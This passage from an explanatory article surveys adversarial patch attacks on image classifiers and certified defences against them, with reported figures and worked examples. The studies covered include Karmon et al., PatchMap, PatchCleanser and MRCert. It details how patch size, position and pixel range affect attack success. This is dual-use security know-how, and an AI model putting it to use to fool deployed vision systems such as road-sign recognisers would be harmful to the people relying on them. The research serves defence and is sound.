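The attack has two versions. In the first, the attacker limits every pixel value to the valid range, here 0 to 1, after each step, so a value that would rise from 0.95 to 1.05 stops at 1. In the second, pixel values can go as far outside that range as the optimisation takes them. No image file or camera can produce such values, so the attacker would have to change the numbers inside the software after it opens the file. Karmon and colleagues compare the second version to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye.

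They first made each patch for one photograph and one place near a corner, using the version without limits. The patch measured 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 picture. An attempt succeeded if the network gave the target label at least 90% confidence within 10,000 steps. The paper reports the results inconsistently. It describes 100 random combinations of photograph, target and place, but reports success in 79% of 110 and later in 75 of 100. Of the 110, the target was the most likely label in 91%, and the original label disappeared in 98%.

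Moving one of these patches by a single pixel made the classifier return to the original label with high confidence. The patches also failed on other photographs, unless Karmon and colleagues copied a border of the original photograph along with the patch.

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, repeated the attack on the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set. They kept the pixel values within the valid range, made a new patch for each photograph, and placed it at random along the border. Inception-v3's accuracy fell from 75.61% to 11.00% with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, and to 0.78% with patches of 60 by 60, or 4% of the picture. JPEG compression, which had removed much of the faint noise in the 2016 experiments, helped little against these patches. At a quality setting of 80, it raised accuracy only from 11.00% to 18.14%.

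### A patch that works in other places

To make a patch that could be moved, Karmon and colleagues placed it at a random spot on a random photograph from a set of 100 at every step, much as Brown and colleagues had done. They stopped once the patch had produced the target label with at least 90% confidence 30 times in a row. They made patches for 14 targets in each version and put every patch in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

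| Pixel values | Target label with at least 90% confidence | Target label most likely | Original label gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the valid range | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |
| Beyond the valid range | 43% | 89% | 100% |

A small patch beside the object can make the classifier assign a chosen label to most photographs, even when the patch's colours are limited to those an image file can store. But its size, angle and brightness stayed fixed during the optimisation, so there is little reason to expect it to work in front of a camera.

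Karmon and colleagues also moved the patches with unlimited values across whole photographs, two pixels at a time. On average, the classifier gave the target label at least 90% confidence at 83% of the positions, compared with 43% in the corner. The corner therefore seems harder than most places. Elsewhere the patch sometimes covered part of the object, which may have helped.

Success also depended on the picture's original label and the target label. With a patch in the valid range, the average probability of the target on banana pictures was 0.98 for "baseball" and 0.06 for "volcano". Nearly every patch did poorly on pictures of academic gowns, where even "baseball" reached only 0.18. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a volcano is harder to imitate in a small square because its overall shape matters more than its local texture. Many of the patches looked somewhat like miniature versions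 of their targets, with fur or eyes.

### Does the patch draw the network's attention?

Brown and colleagues attribute the success of patches to the way people train classifiers. A photograph may show several things, but only one label is correct, so the network has to learn which item is the most salient. A patch can then determine the predicted label by being "much more salient than objects in the real world".

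Karmon and colleagues tested this idea by checking where a patched picture would have to change to remove the error. They followed the gradient over the whole picture, either towards the original label or away from the target, and added up the size of the changes at each pixel. They then found the 42-by-42 window with the most change and checked whether it overlapped the patch. If the network were responding only to the patch, one might expect most of the change to be there.

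The window with the largest change seldom overlapped the patch, whether windows were ranked by their largest single change or by their total change. For patches within the valid range, the window with the largest total overlapped the patch in 5.2% to 5.4% of the pictures. On every other measure, the rate was 0.7% or less. Most of these rates are below chance, since a window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.7% of the time. In one example, the network labeled a sports car with a patch "iPod" with 98% confidence, but the gradient mainly strengthened the front of the car and barely changed the patch.

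This is weaker evidence against Brown and colleagues than it seems, because a gradient shows where a small change would have the most effect, which may not be where the error came from. In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, the attacker set pixel 4 to its maximum, which cut dog's lead over cat by 506, nearly all of it. The attacker never changed pixel 3, but the gradient would rank it equally with pixel 4 because their weights are the same size. Karmon and colleagues limit their claim to what the gradients show.

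Other ways of measuring attention do highlight the patch. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) used Grad-CAM, a common method of mapping which parts of a picture a network relies on. When the picture contained an adversarial patch, the maps highlighted mainly the patch. Pasting in an ordinary picture the same way did not change the maps.

Some defences use this kind of map to find the patch. Naseer and colleagues tested one by Jamie Hayes that locates the most salient area and alters it before classification. Against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, it raised accuracy from 11.00% to 67.70%. On unaltered photographs, it lowered accuracy from 75.61% to 52.77%, because there the map highlights the real object. These results fit Brown and colleagues' explanation well, though the patches, like those in the gradient test, were made for single photographs rather than for many. *Jujutsu*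 (2021), another such defence, first averages the map over small areas, because a single strong pixel elsewhere can otherwise be mistaken for the patch.

*PatchGuard* (2020) offers a more mechanical explanation. In ResNet-50, each local feature used for the final scores depends on a region of up to 483 by 483 pixels. That is larger than an entire 224-by-224 picture, so even a small patch can affect most of the features. The patch can also produce very large feature values, which dominate when the network adds the features up.

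Suppose a network averages the evidence from 49 positions. At 45 of them "dog" scores 2 and "toaster" scores 0, while at the four positions nearest the patch "dog" scores 0 and "toaster" scores 30. The averages are 1.84 for "dog" and 2.45 for "toaster", so the network outputs "toaster" even though "dog" scores higher at 45 positions. This explanation is compatible with the one about salience, since it describes how a small area could dominate. It is limited, because each feature depends mostly on the centre of its region, and a patch far from that centre has little influence on it.

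*DOEPatch* (2023), which studies patches that hide people from detectors, finds "no comprehensive explanation" of how patches work. In one of its examples, the patch attracted all the detector's attention and was itself mislabeled. In another, the patch drew attention away from the person, who went undetected. Brown and colleagues had expected a toaster patch not to change a detector's other results.

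The type of network may matter too. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tried the ten ready-made patches of Pintor and colleagues on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.70% to 60.85%, but that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, fell only from 85.10% to 82.68%. They conclude that transformers are more resistant. But Pintor and colleagues had computed the patches on three CNNs, so the patches may simply transfer poorly to a different design. Yuan and Zhang's printed patches, computed with a transformer's own weights, fooled it fairly often.

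### How much the position matters

Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) built the *PatchMap* benchmark, described in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, by moving the same ten patches across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels and recording ResNet-50's label at each position. Its roughly 110 million predictions cover less than 1% of the possible combinations of picture, patch, size and position, although they call it exhaustive. They used only photographs that the network classified correctly without a patch, and counted any wrong label as a success.

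The "electric guitar" patch, at 50 by 50 pixels (5% of the picture), worked in at least one position on 94% of the photographs. At 10 by 10 pixels (0.2% of the picture), it still did so on 71%. To find the best position, an attacker would have to try thousands for every photograph, so these figures describe the worst case for the defender.

Kimhi and colleagues also compared three simple rules for placing a patch: at a random position, at the best of four fixed positions around the centre, or where it covers the most object pixels, as marked by a separate network. The table gives the success rates for the "plate" patch at 50 by 50 pixels.

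| Network | Random | Fixed | On the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39% | 32% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| ResNet-18 | 57% | 46% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 48% | 41% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 37% | 35% | 43% |

Covering the object helped the attack on every network, but only by 3 to 7 percentage points over a random position. Many random positions also overlap the object, so the gain over a patch that avoids it entirely could be larger. The test didn't include a plain square in the same positions, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from hiding the object rather than from the pattern.

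An earlier study, *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020), found that putting patches on the most salient regions gave only a slight, statistically insignificant gain. Putting the patch in the same kind of place as during its optimisation mattered more. The two results may not conflict, because the 2020 study used patches with a target label, and covering the object does little to produce that label. An attacker who wants a chosen label may therefore lose little by staying off the object.

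### Covering the patch with masks

A defender who covers the right region removes every pixel the patch altered, and if the patch is beside the object, the object stays visible. This defense doesn't work against noise spread over the whole picture.

The difficulty is finding the region. Naseer and colleagues looked for areas with abrupt changes in colour and smoothed them, which kept accuracy at 70.90% against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. But an attacker who knows how a defence finds patches can try to design a patch that it misses. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments showing that both Naseer's defence and Hayes's are vulnerable.

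*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoids the search by covering every region in turn. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks, at least one of which covers the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224, or 2% of the area, 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels are enough. They form a six by six grid and start at most 33 pixels apart. Counting from zero, a patch that begins at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63, the last pixel of the first mask, and one that begins at pixel 33 fits into the second.

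The defence then works in two rounds:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they don't, take each mask whose label differs from the majority's and add every mask in the set as a second one. If the label stays the same throughout, return it. If no mask passes this test, return the majority's label.

Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a toaster patch, and the defence tries 36 masks on it, one at a time. When one mask covers the patch, the classifier outputs "dog". Another mask covers the dog's ears but not the patch, and the classifier outputs "seal". With the other 34, it outputs "toaster". In the second round, the image labelled "dog" keeps its label wherever the defence places a second mask, because the patch is already covered. In the image labelled "seal", one of the second masks covers the patch and changes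 the label, so the defence rejects "seal". It returns "dog", although most of the first-round labels were "toaster".

Xiang and colleagues prove that this always works if the network labels the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks, counting single masks as pairs, there are 666 cases to check. If they all pass, none of the three ways to return a label can produce a wrong one:

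- The first labels can't all agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the correct label.
- A wrong majority can't win by default, because the mask that covers the patch disagrees with it and passes the second round.

The proof doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so it also holds against an attacker who knows the defence and all the weights. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass the check. It is a lower limit on accuracy under a real attack.

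The table gives the results on ImageNet for one square patch anywhere in the picture.

| Patch size | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, certified | ViT, clean | ViT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 58.4% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 81.6% | 53.0% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 81.4% | 50.0% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

The defence lowers accuracy on clean pictures by less than one percentage point. The best earlier method classified only 54.6% of clean pictures correctly and certified 26.0% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art among certified defences for single-label classifiers.

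A patch the size of Karmon and colleagues' would fall within these limits, but the toaster patch was often larger. The ViT's certified accuracy is 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering 25%. If the patch is larger than the defender assumed, the guarantee no longer holds. Overestimating the patch's size is safer, since this barely affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually.

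Two patches are harder to defend against than one, because the masks must cover both. In a test with 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches that each covered 1% of the picture and 63.2% for a single patch that covered 2%. The method is also slow. The ViT took about 0.67 seconds per picture with 36 masks. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

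### Certificates in use, 2026

PatchCleanser's check needs a clean picture and its correct label, and someone who receives a picture from a camera may have neither. Zhou and colleagues point out that using the network's own label instead doesn't solve this. If a patch has changed the network's label, the picture can't pass the check, even when the defence recovers the correct label.

Their own method, MRCert, can certify a picture that may already contain a patch. It looks for one mask after which no three further masks change the label. The first mask can remove the existing patch, and the others allow for a second one. If the picture contains at most one patch of the assumed size, the certificate means that the network would give the clean picture the same label, so the label is wrong if the network misclassifies the clean picture.

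They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which covered 0.5% of each picture. Of the pictures that fooled the undefended network, MRCert gave a correct, certified label to 35.1%. PatchCURE, a successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. But the extra masks make the check harder to pass. On clean pictures, with an assumed patch of 32 by 32 pixels, MRCert certified 39.5% and PatchCURE 53.4%.

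The most recent result is from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which combined PatchCleanser with a ResNet-50 that recognises German road signs and assumed a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. The network classified 99.2% of the clean signs correctly, but the defence could certify only 4.8%. A mask over the middle of a speed limit sign hides the digits, and without them a 30 looks like an 80. A smaller CNN misclassified about 3% of signs with a single mask at the border and 50% to 59% with one over the centre.

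Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the network on signs covered by random pairs of the defence's masks, choosing central masks more often. This taught the network to use whatever parts of the sign remained visible. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, while accuracy on clean signs with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still applies because they changed only the training.

The comparison somewhat favors the method of Saxena and colleagues, because they call the version with ordinary training the original PatchCleanser, although Xiang and colleagues had also trained their networks on partly covered pictures. Any training on such pictures might therefore produce some of the improvement. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test signs, trained each network once and tested no printed patches. Their guarantee covers only a single square patch, so it wouldn't apply to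 the stop sign of 2017, which had several separate stickers.
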